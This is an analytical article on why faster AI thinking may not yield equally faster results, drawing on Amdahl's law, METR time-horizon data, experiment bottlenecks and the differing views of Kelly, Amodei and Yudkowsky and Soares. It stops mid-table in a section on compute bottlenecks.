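# How physical, energy and data limits could hold back what faster-than-human AI achieves

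## Why faster thinking does not give equally faster results

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already do some intellectual work much faster than people, such as writing software, searching the scientific literature and proving theorems. The companies that build them aim to automate AI research itself. But a drug candidate that an AI proposes in an afternoon still has to be tested in cells, then animals, then patients, and someone has to build the power plants and chips that the AI runs on. An AI that reasons 10 or 100 times faster than a person and runs in many copies will therefore not necessarily deliver cures, machines or better forecasts 10 or 100 times sooner.

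### Speed, copies and quality

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper with co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic, describes a coming AI research workforce that is "larger, smarter, and faster". These qualities speed up research in different ways. An AI that thinks 100 times faster than an engineer does forty hours of reasoning in 24 minutes. A hundred copies at human speed do the same amount of reasoning per hour, but if every step of an argument depends on the one before, they finish that argument no sooner than a single copy would. A smarter researcher may see that half of the planned steps are unnecessary.

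Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer could have enough computing power to run copies equivalent to at least millions of top human researchers. But they also point out that extra researchers duplicate one another's efforts and struggle to split up the most valuable work. Software managers have known a version of this problem since 1975 as Brooks's law, which says that adding people to a late project adds communication between them that cancels out the gain. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies this law to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks of many steps on their own.

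Baking bread is a decent model of the difference. Say a baker kneads for 20 minutes, the dough rises for two hours and the loaf bakes for 40 minutes. These steps are serial, meaning that each can start only after the one before has finished. Different loaves can be made in parallel, so ten bakers with ten ovens can make ten loaves in three hours, but they cannot make one loaf in 18 minutes. A baker whose hands move ten times faster kneads in two minutes but still needs 2 hours and 42 minutes to make a loaf.

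The gain from faster thinking also depends on whether the task is to find something out or to act on the finding, which can require building a factory, moving goods or treating patients. Chan and colleagues use vaccines as an example. AI could speed up the design of both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus then copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine, ship it and give it to each recipient.

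### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made the relevant argument in 1967 about machines with many processors, and writers on AI now use it for whole projects. Let p be the share of the original time that goes into work which AI speeds up, and let s be the factor by which that work gets faster. The whole project then becomes S times faster, where

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 80 for thinking and 20 for everything else. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, its 80 days shrink to 0.8. The other 20 days don't change, so the project takes 20.8 days, which is 4.8 times faster. Even if thinking took no time, the project would still take 20 days, so faster thinking alone could make it at most 5 times faster. In general, the limit is 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of the original time spent thinking.

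| Share of the work that speeds up (p) | Whole project, if that share goes 10 times faster | Whole project, if it goes 100 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 times | 1.2 times | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50.3 times | 100 times |

Once thinking is fast, nearly all the remaining gains come from shortening the rest of the work. If thinking takes up 80 days of a 100-day project, going from 10 times faster thinking to 100 times raises the project's overall speedup from 3.6 to 4.8 times. Halving the other 20 days as well would raise it to 9.3 times.

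Speeding up a small share of a job does little to speed up the whole. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, gives an example in which generating a candidate design takes a fifth of the total time. Making that step 20 times faster makes the whole job only 1.235 times faster. The one-fifth figure is an illustrative assumption, and the share of the job that AI speeds up grows once it also takes on specification, debugging and checking.

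The formula adds up the stages as if they never overlapped. In practice, people write up one experiment while the next is running, so the sum overstates the total time. Even with overlap, a project can't finish sooner than its longest chain of steps that must happen one after another.

### When the split itself changes

The weak point in applying Amdahl's law to research is the assumption that p, the share of the work that can be sped up, is fixed. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) lists a fixed split between serial and parallel parts among the assumptions that modern computers no longer meet. Research projects don't meet it either, because a fast thinker has no reason to follow a plan that people made for slow ones.

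*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superhuman AI, begins with an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a task that aren't sped up limit the overall gain. Someone spends three hours on a shopping trip, two of them on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, which is only 2.5 times faster, because the hour in the shop hasn't changed. The page then lists ways that more thought can also reduce the time spent waiting for experiments. Old observations may already contain the answer. A faster test may be as reliable as the slow one, or many quick, unreliable tests run in parallel may together be as good as one reliable test. An engineer can also skip the test by building a device that works whatever the result would have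 been.

The 20 days of other work in the 100-day project might be four five-day experiments, run one after another. A researcher with almost unlimited time to think might find that existing data settle one of the four questions and that two of the remaining experiments can run at the same time. That leaves two rounds of experiments, which take ten days. The whole project then takes 10.8 days and is 9.3 times faster, well above the ceiling of 5. The law's arithmetic is still correct, but that ceiling assumed the original plan, with its 20 days of other work.

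How far results would lag behind faster thinking in practice is an open question, and the Human Genome Project offers evidence on both sides. Planners gave the project fifteen years and a budget of $3 billion. Its scientists finished in thirteen years for about $2.7 billion, and they mapped most of the genome in the last two of those years, using better methods and equipment. The late acceleration was impressive, but the project finished only two years early, and people had to develop and build the better equipment first.

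Extra thinkers can also take on more work instead of finishing the same work sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* discusses Amdahl's law alongside Gustafson's law of 1988, under which more processors can handle a larger job in the same time, even when they cannot finish a fixed job much sooner. A hundred research projects run side by side may produce a hundred times as many findings per year, while each project takes as long as before. This is nearly as good as speed for someone who wants many new materials, but it may not help a patient waiting for one particular drug at all.

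### Complements and substitutes

Whether thought can replace the rest of the work depends on whether the two are what economists call substitutes or complements. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one makes up for less of the other, as with oil and butter in a dough. They are complements if a shortage of one limits the output no matter how much there is of the other. For example, a baker with a ton of yeast and one kilo of flour can make only as much bread as the flour allows.

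Thinking and measuring can be substitutes or complements. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, an essay from Los Alamos National Laboratory, DeBardeleben (2026) argues that no amount of inference can supply a measurement nobody has made. He accepts much of the objection that capable AI would make even choosing and checking hypotheses easy, since both consist largely of reasoning. A good simulation can replace some experiments by ruling out many candidates before they reach a laboratory. But people can trust the simulation only as far as they have tested it against data from the world, which makes computing and experiment complements as well. DeBardeleben notes that an AI can write a detailed answer in seconds, while the measurements to support it may take weeks.

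### What can hold results back

Waiting is the most familiar limit. Cells need time to divide, and patients need time to recover or relapse. Such waiting is part of a project's non-compressible time, which neither faster thinking nor faster physical work can shorten. Physical work can speed up, though perhaps by less than thinking. For biomedical research, *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) models a speedup of about 100 times for thinking work and about 25 times for physical work.

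When data are missing, AI cannot find the answer until somebody takes the measurement, even if the computation would then be quick. In chaotic systems such as the weather, even forecasts based on good data fail after a limited time, because tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Equipment also limits progress, since AI needs chips and electricity, robots need metal and motors, and people or machines have to make all of it with the factories that exist at the time.

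Perception and judgement are harder to classify. A robot may lack the touch for work that a laboratory technician does without thinking, and much of the technician's skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and cannot fully write it down. Other tasks, such as choosing a research question, have no quick and objective test of success. An AI may one day do these tasks as well as anyone, but thinking faster is of limited use if it cannot tell whether its last attempt was good.

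These limits are all physical or technical, but people easily confuse them with delays that laws, customs and organisations impose. Chan and colleagues, for instance, give three reasons why even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much: the time needed to run experiments, to create supply chains for special materials, and to comply with regulation. A parliament can vote to shorten the time regulation takes, but not the time cells take to divide. A rough test is to imagine that every official, committee and owner agreed at once to every request, and to count any delay that remained as physical.

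Real delays can have both institutional and physical causes. At a large research facility, DeBardeleben writes, a specimen may need preparation and the site may require a safety review before the instrument can run. In a drug trial, the regulator may require survival data, but the time needed to collect it depends on the disease. Blaming such a delay entirely on either bureaucracy or biology leads to a wrong estimate of how much of it AI could remove.

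### How long and how fast in late 2026

The best-known measure of what AI can do on its own is the "50% time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task at which a system succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that length here means how long a human expert needs. A one-week horizon therefore does not show how long the AI itself takes.

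On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This second-hand figure is for a new set of tasks. On an older set, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

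METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon reported as 40 hours could be anywhere from 17 to 92. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

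A larger doubt is whether benchmark tasks resemble real work. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, observes that METR's tasks, like those of most benchmarks, are self-contained and easy to verify, while real jobs depend on other people and on shifting goals. The November update added more open-ended work, and the systems did worse on it. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles far shorter tasks in real research than the benchmark trend implies.

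DeBardeleben cites OpenAI's measurement that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. This figure measures effort rather than results, and OpenAI treats it as preliminary.

METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026 after 11 weeks inside the company, comes closer to comparing effort with results. Staff with access to the best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. Yet the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen only 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's overall range for the speed-up as 1.3 to 3 times, which covers kinds of task that are easy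 to measure. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out.

Amdahl's law could account for a gap of that size. If slightly over half of the work became 12 times faster and the rest didn't change, the whole would be 1.9 times as fast. But the 12 comes from informal polls and interviews, in which people may overrate themselves or their tools. It also describes the newest model, while the 1.9 covers a whole year in which the models kept improving. METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress at Anthropic.

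## Three views on how much the physical world limits AI

Almost everyone who writes on this subject accepts that AI will speed up research and that some experiments will still take months or years. They disagree about how much of the waiting a capable enough AI could avoid. Kevin Kelly, Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Nathan DeBardeleben expect the physical world to keep limiting how fast progress happens. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects biology to move about ten times faster than it does now. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that a fast enough mind would find ways to avoid most of the waiting.

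### The world sets the pace

In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium, Kelly attacks a story told by people who expected a technological "singularity". In the story, a superhuman AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, learns to design artificial proteins a few hours later, and emails orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine, which builds better machines. Kelly thinks this story confuses intelligence with work. He uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that thinking hard enough about a problem is sufficient to solve it.

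Kelly's main example is ageing. He argues that nobody could work out how cells age by reading every biology paper, because the papers don't contain the answer. People would have to run many more experiments, which can't go faster than a cell's metabolism. Similarly, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly expects people to simulate cells one day and to run the simulations much faster than life, but they would still have to check the simulations against living cells, at the living cells' speed.

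When Kelly reposted the essay, a reader objected that biologists, economists and astrophysicists already use "digital twins", which are detailed computer models of real systems. Experimenting on such a model is a kind of thinking. Old records also make Kelly's distinction between thinking and experimenting less clear. If a laboratory kept good records of an earlier generation of mice, researchers can check a simulation of ageing mice against them without waiting for a new generation to grow old.

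Kelly also concedes more than his closing advice to relax suggests. He hopes AI will speed up discovery significantly, but he rules out a burst of discoveries within a day or a year of its arrival. A tenfold speed-up that took several years to show results would fit nearly everything in the essay.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Electric generators had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came once factory owners had rearranged whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

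Their comparison of AlphaZero with self-driving cars comes closer to describing a physical limit. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve in a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in harder conditions and the driving supplies data for better software, but that loop took more than two decades. Unlike a lost game of chess, a mistake on the road can kill someone, so developers had to be cautious about expanding the driving in each round.

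Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same wherever AI has to learn by experimenting on people, as in drug testing or economic policy. Much of what organisations know is also unwritten, so AI may have to go through this learning separately in each industry, or even each firm. They also argue that in a few fields, such as election forecasting, trained people already perform close to the best possible, because the rest depends on chance.

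Much of this delay would disappear if every official and owner agreed to every request. A country that tolerated more deaths on its roads could have collected driving data sooner. The two decades also include the time engineers spent inventing the software, which faster thinkers would shorten. The comparison with AlphaZero doesn't separate that time from the time spent collecting driving data. A smaller limit would remain, because a car can learn about a rare situation on real roads only when that situation comes up.

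DeBardeleben starts from a premise far more favourable to AI, that machines do nearly every scientific task that needs only a computer, and do it better, faster and more cheaply than people. He calls the result a "scarcity inversion", in which reasoning, now scarce, becomes plentiful and four other things hold science back. Somebody has to choose which of countless plausible ideas to pursue, and testing them takes physical access to instruments and materials. Scientists then have to establish which claims the evidence supports, and an institution has to decide whether to act on those claims and answer for the consequences. He exempts mathematics and parts of computer science, where a computer can both propose ideas and check them.

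He illustrates this with a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations cut them to 40. The programme picks six to synthesise, but the instrument schedule has room to measure only two. Proposing 20,000 compositions would not create a third slot. Better reasoning could still help a great deal by filling the two slots with better candidates. If it raised the chance that a measured candidate works from one in twenty to one in two, the same two slots would yield ten times as many successes. If every measured candidate worked, the gain would be twentyfold, and only more instrument time could increase it further.

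DeBardeleben raises the objection that AI would make selection and validation easy too, and replies that measurements and authority have to come from outside the computer. This reply works for only part of his list, because selecting ideas takes only reasoning. He cites evidence that machines are still poor at it. One hypothesis-generating system, run for as many as 2,000 rounds, stopped moving away from its starting ideas after a few hundred, although it kept finding new links among them. But that is a weakness of present systems, and his premise was that such weaknesses had gone.

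By the same reasoning, validation stays scarce only where it needs new measurements. Accountable authority is not a physical limit. Physical access is the part of the inversion that holds up, but DeBardeleben thinks closed-loop laboratories, in which AI agents choose the next experiment and run the instruments, can ease this limit somewhat. These laboratories help most where scientists can standardise samples and procedures, and least in fields that depend on unique observations or very large facilities.

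### Real limits with room for a large speed-up

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei rejects both the idea of an instant singularity and the idea that superhuman intelligence would add very little. He asks what would happen after "powerful AI" arrives. He defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, can operate laboratory equipment through a computer, and runs in millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

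Economists ask how much extra output one more worker or machine would bring. Amodei proposes asking the same about intelligence, and calls the answer the marginal returns to intelligence. An air force with more pilots than planes gains little from another pilot, and a laboratory with more ideas than it can test may gain little from another idea. Amodei lists five factors that could similarly limit the gains from more intelligence.

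- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals take time to grow, and many experiments have to come one after another because each builds on the last.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are complex or chaotic by nature, so that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than today's computers.
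- People impose constraints through laws, habits and the duty not to harm anyone.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

Kelly's case rests on the first two. Amodei disagrees with him about how long such limits last. In the short run, a biologist who needs results from live animals has to wait for the animals. In the long run, an AI might invent a way to learn the same thing from cells in a dish, or help build the bigger accelerator that the physicists lack. Amodei therefore expects the other factors to severely limit what intelligence can achieve at first. He expects AI to find ways around more and more of them over time, but never around the laws of physics.

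His main estimate is that powerful AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He thinks more than half of all progress in biology comes from a small class of discoveries, made about once a year. Most are tools for measuring living things or intervening in them precisely, such as CRISPR gene editing, genome sequencing and new kinds of microscope. His estimate assumes that AI would make these discoveries ten times as often, and that the rest of biology and medicine mostly follows from them.

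Amodei's argument depends mainly on the claim that more talent would produce these discoveries ten times as often. He offers several signs that talent, rather than waiting, limits the rate of discovery. A tiny number of researchers make most of the discoveries, and often the same people make several. The successful projects were often small and unpromising at first. Many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. For example, scientists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Many of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so millions of AI copies could work on them at the same time.

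CRISPR is good evidence that thought was missing, but the example was chosen with hindsight. Bacteria have many odd features, and nobody in the 1980s could know which one would become a tool without trying some of them out. It is also uncertain how much more frequent discoveries would speed up progress overall. If key discoveries account for half of progress and come ten times as often, while the other half continues at today's rate, biology as a whole would move 5.5 times as fast. Ten years would then bring 55 years' worth of progress, which is still a huge change but at the very bottom of his range.

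Drug developers have a more practical doubt. In Asterisk's *AI After Drug Development*, a researcher working on machine learning for the clinical stage says the field very rarely lacks interesting ideas at the start, but testing each one is enormously expensive. Amodei would answer that the AI he describes does far more than supply ideas or analyse data, because it also designs and directs experiments and invents better methods of measurement. He would add that better drugs would need smaller and quicker trials, a claim that should be considered alongside the evidence on clinical trials.

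Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one, although the average rate in both cases is at least a hundred times today's. This is because he thinks of waiting as a fixed delay. Experiments take a certain time, and researchers have to repeat the cycle of trying and learning a certain number of times, however clever they are. Thousands of projects could each go through many such cycles in ten years, but very few in one year, however many projects run at once. He also points out that even if AI doubled the human lifespan within ten years, people might not yet know that it had.

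Critics of the essay objected that its AI stays near the level of the best human scientists. The AI is somewhat smarter than those scientists, much faster and very numerous, but it hardly seems to improve for 5 to 10 years. If AI goes on to design much better AI, the later systems might find shortcuts that no Nobel Prize winner would see. The critics also argued that even ordinary humanoid robots could run laboratory experiments far faster than people do, and that a large industrial expansion of the kind some forecasters expect would supply far more computing power.

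Amodei anticipates part of this in a footnote. He thinks AI probably will build more powerful AI, but that the effect will be smaller than people imagine because returns to intelligence diminish once other factors limit progress. This is hard to reconcile with his long-run argument. If intelligence gradually finds ways around the other factors, greater intelligence should presumably find them sooner, unless most of the time goes into building and testing the workarounds. It may, but the essay doesn't show that. In another footnote, he suggests that the pace he describes is close to the most that society could absorb without extreme turbulence, so some of the caution in his estimate may reflect social limits rather than biological ones.

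Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) keeps the same definition of powerful AI, but says that AI may be only one to two years from building its next generation on its own. That makes it harder to assume that AI will stay near top human level for a decade. In August 2026 he restated the tenfold rate and the 50 to 100 years of progress in a post on X, according to Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses*. A month earlier he had told the health news site STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress a year, as IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster* reports. He blamed the limits of current AI, researchers' ability to use it, and the infrastructure around research.

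By November, Amodei's claim sounded firmer. *Disease relics* (Reece, 2026) quotes him as saying that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past", which he thinks will take less than a decade. The date has barely changed, since the aggressive timeline of 7 to 12 years in his 2024 essay ends in late 2036. But he counted the 5 to 10 years in the essay from the arrival of powerful AI, a condition that EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* reports alongside the new statement. In the essay, he also expected some rare cancers to persist and thought damage from existing Alzheimer's might be very difficult to reverse. The November statement comes from a video for investors in Anthropic's stock market flotation, so the essay is the better guide to his reasoning.

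Anthropic's spending is consistent with the view that thinking alone is not enough. The company is hiring biologists and building "wet" laboratories, where people handle cells and chemicals, according to SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (2026).

### Fast minds work around the limits

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even brilliant minds must sometimes wait for results. In the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that fast thinkers would look for ways to shorten the wait. They imagine a civilisation of people like Marie Curie and John von Neumann who think 10,000 times faster than humans. A week-long cell culture would last about 190 years in their thinking time, giving them a strong reason to look for a quicker method and plenty of time to do so.

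The If Anyone Builds It supplement lists six ways to do so. Each of them works under some conditions and not under others.

| Way of saving experiments | Where it stops working |
|---|---|
| Find the answer in existing observations | Nobody recorded what matters |
| Find a faster test that is just as reliable | Only the slow outcome itself is trustworthy |
| Run many quick, less reliable tests in parallel | All the tests share the same error |
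| Test many things at once and untangle the results | The data cannot tell the separate effects apart |
| Build devices that run the experiments faster | The process under study is itself slow, or the device takes too long to build |
| Build something that works under every likely answer | There are too many possible answers, or the true one is not on the list |

For the first, the supplement points to AI systems that learned to control robots, sometimes purely in simulation. Running many rough tests helps because averaging reduces random error. If the tests' errors are random and independent, the average of a hundred tests has a tenth of the error of one. But averaging can't correct an error that all the tests share. For example, a hundred tests on liver cells will all miss a side effect that appears only in the heart.

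Some suggestions involve faster devices. Instead of ordering drugs from a laboratory one at a time, an AI might order a single bacterium with genes for making all of them. It might also design a bacterium that responds to radio signals, so that it could direct the chemistry without waiting for people. Both ideas appear in the supplement as questions. An AI would still have to design, make and debug such organisms, and the first rounds of that work would be as slow as current laboratory work.

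Designing for every possible answer to an open question is practical when there are few answers. According to the supplement, engineers prepared GPS satellites to keep time whether or not Einstein's theory was correct, so nobody had to settle the question before launch. But ten independent yes-or-no questions have 1,024 combinations of answers, and there may be no drug that is safe under all of them.

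Space probes are another of the supplement's examples. Because launches cost so much, engineers think for years before one and equip the probe with general-purpose instruments that they can control from Earth. Software engineers, whose experiments are nearly free, try things and fix what breaks. This contrast shows that people replace trials with thought when trials are expensive. But physicists can already calculate a probe's flight very accurately, while nobody has equations that accurate for a sick patient.

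The supplement's main example of people tackling a bottleneck is the Human Genome Project, whose scientists mapped most of the genome in the last two of its thirteen years. Even if "most" means just over half, they worked at least 5.5 times as fast in those two years as on average in the first eleven. Better tools can produce that kind of speedup, which supports the idea of building faster devices. But the scientists still had to read the DNA rather than work it out by reasoning, and reading DNA is unusually easy to speed up because it consists of the same operation repeated a huge number of times. A better machine or a second machine helps immediately with that kind of task, but neither would help a researcher who has to watch one patient for five years.

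The supplement's boldest example is general relativity. According to the supplement, eight years passed before anyone tested Einstein's theory on new data, when Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington measured the bending of starlight during the solar eclipse of 29 May 1919. Its argument is that the wait held up no real progress, because careful thinkers could already see that the theory was right. The theory explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong.

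The eight-year figure is correct only if counted from 1911, when Einstein published an early prediction that starlight would bend by about half the amount the finished theory gives. He completed the theory in November 1915, three and a half years before the eclipse. This history supports the supplement's case in one respect, because Einstein corrected the 1911 prediction by further thought before any eclipse had tested it.

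But Einstein did have data to work with. Mercury's closest point to the Sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, which is less than half an arcsecond a year. Astronomers could detect so small a drift only because their predecessors had recorded Mercury's position over many decades. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported the discrepancy in 1859, twenty years before Einstein was born, so Einstein didn't have to wait for the observations. The supplement says that the Mercury data predated the theory, and praises Einstein for deducing so much from so little. The case shows that existing data can contain an answer nobody has yet worked out, but it doesn't show that a thinker can do without data.

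A rule of probability makes the difference exact. For two rival theories A and B,

odds of A over B after the data = odds before × (probability of the data if A is true / probability of the data if B is true)

For Mercury's orbit, the fraction strongly favoured Einstein's theory, which took a great thinker to find. Where two theories predict every existing observation equally well, the fraction is 1, and more thought about those observations cannot show which is right. A thinker may still prefer the simpler theory, or find an overlooked record on which the two disagree. Otherwise somebody has to measure something new. Yudkowsky's short story "That Alien Message" takes the optimistic view much further by imagining minds that infer a great deal about a foreign universe from very little data.

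The supplement also suggests tests of relativity that are quicker than waiting for an eclipse, such as building telescopes to observe the effects of black holes or comparing clocks on satellites, which would take less than a day. The clock comparison is that quick only if satellites already exist, and in 1915 people would first have had to invent spaceflight.

### The facts on which the views part

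A simple model shows how far apart the three views are. Let a project need n rounds of experiment, one after another, each with c months of thinking and w months of waiting. It then takes

T = n × (c + w)

A project with ten rounds, each with three months of thinking and three of waiting, takes 60 months. If AI cuts the thinking to almost nothing, the project takes 30 months and is twice as fast, which is roughly Kelly's view. If the AI also plans so well that five rounds are enough, the project takes 15 months and is four times as fast. If it also finds a test that takes one month instead of three, the project takes five months and is twelve times as fast. Amodei allows for all of these savings, but thinks that the number of rounds (n) and the wait in each round (w) have minimum values. Much of the progress he expects comes from running many projects at once, which doesn't shorten any of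 them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect determined minds to push both n and w much lower than people would guess.

The number of rounds of experiment a problem needs depends partly on what existing data already contain. For some questions, those data may be enough once someone finds a better theory, as happened with Mercury's orbit. For others, nobody has taken the necessary measurements. The mix probably varies by field, so a single example from physics or biology can't show what is true in general.

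The minimum wait depends on whether a quicker test can replace the slow one. Researchers can check this by comparing the two on past cases, but when outcomes take a long time to appear, they need years of records. The wait also depends on how long the quicker tools take to build. A tool that makes experiments ten times faster but takes eight years to develop is little help to anyone hoping for results within ten years.

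Returns to intelligence above the human level are the hardest to measure, because nobody has observed them outside fields such as chess, where experiments take almost no time or money. The argument in Amodei's footnote depends on these returns falling off soon after the level of the best scientists, while his critics' argument depends on that not happening. Another factor is the share of today's waiting that comes from rules, budgets and caution. Narayanan and Kapoor think much of this waiting will keep slowing progress. Amodei thinks that bureaucracy adds unnecessary time to drug trials, but that the trials are slow mostly because they test drugs that barely work.

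## Research done entirely on computers: mathematics and AI development

Mathematics research can run entirely on computers, with no experiments to wait for. If waiting for the physical world were the only limit on research, mathematics should be among the first fields to speed up, and parts of it have. AI development also happens on computers, but researchers have to test most of their ideas by training or running models, which takes chips and time.

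### Mathematics

One problem that needs no experiments is finding the largest possible network in which no point has more than a given number of links (the "degree") and any two points lie within a given number of steps of each other (the "diameter"). With at most three links per point and two steps between points, the largest network has ten points, made up of any starting point, its three neighbours and two more points linked to each neighbour (1 + 3 + 6 = 10). For most larger values nobody knows the answer, so enthusiasts and researchers keep a table of the largest known networks for 126 combinations of degree and diameter.

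This table changed fast in 2026. DeBardeleben reports 192 record replacements in its log up to 7 October, or about one every day and a half. They were spread over 80 of the 126 entries, an average of 2.4 for each entry that changed. The burst came as AI-assisted search systems arrived, though DeBardeleben warns that the log is incomplete for earlier years and that the timing doesn't prove AI was the cause. A network one point larger than the old one also counts the same as a network twice the size.

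The problem suits machines because a computer can check each candidate quickly, by counting the links at each point and measuring the shortest path between every pair. A search program can therefore be wrong millions of times and still make progress. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve also relies on fast checking. A language model rewrites a program, an automatic test scores the new version, and the results guide the next round of changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous method needed 49, and nobody had improved on it in this setting for 56 years.

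Proofs are harder to score than networks, but mathematicians can write them in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 open problems, and in October 2026 it released 722 manuscripts from the model, grouped into 372 families of results. According to DeBardeleben, OpenAI says an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro.

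If each family settled a different problem, the model succeeded on about one problem in eleven. The rest didn't require experiments, so presumably they were too hard for the model, or at least too hard to solve in the time OpenAI gave it. The difficulty of the problems would still limit research even if every physical delay were removed.

Not all 722 manuscripts can be counted as established mathematics yet. Many of the proofs have Lean versions, but others exist only as ordinary text and may contain errors. DeBardeleben likewise describes an earlier OpenAI result, which as many as 10,000 agents helped produce, as a "claimed" proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. Even when a proof has a Lean version, a mathematician still has to confirm that its definitions express the original problem, because Lean checks only that the conclusion follows from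 those definitions.

DeBardeleben expects this work, along with independent review, correction and absorption into the mathematical record, to become the slow part. At a week per manuscript, one referee would need nearly 14 years to get through the October release. But AI can do much of the checking too, so the delay isn't physical like the time a cell culture takes to grow. Human reading stays slow, but it delays a result only where people have to understand the result before anyone can use it. A mathematician who wants to borrow the technique behind a proof has to read the proof, while a faster way of multiplying grids of numbers saves time as soon as someone installs it, whether or not anyone knows why it works.

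### AI research needs chips as well as ideas

Whitfill and Wu (2025) note in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that AlphaEvolve also found improvements that cut the time needed to train a large language model by 1%. This gain is small, but more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers to look for further gains. If progress kept accelerating this way with a fixed stock of chips, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

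Sceptics object that researchers can only find out whether a new training method works by training a model with it. This requires experiment compute, which is the computing power used to test ideas rather than to run the AI researchers themselves. If millions of AI researchers shared a fixed number of chips for experiments, most might spend their time waiting to use them.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note that argues against the sceptics, first puts their case in its most precise form. It uses a formula that economists apply to whole economies and industries, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

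Y = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here K is experiment compute, L is research labour (human or AI), and Y is the pace of software progress. The number α is the weight given to compute, and ρ measures how easily labour can substitute for compute. We set K, L and Y to 1 today and hold K at 1 while L grows.

If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so Y approaches α^(1/ρ). With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, this limit is 0.5^(−5), or 32, so even an unlimited supply of perfect researchers would make progress at most 32 times as fast as today. If ρ is positive, L^ρ grows without limit, so Y has no cap. If ρ is exactly 0, the formula becomes Y = K^α × L^(1−α), which also has no cap, although with α = 0.5, making progress ten times as fast takes a hundred times the labour.

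| ρ (with α = 0.5 and compute fixed) | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 1 million times | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
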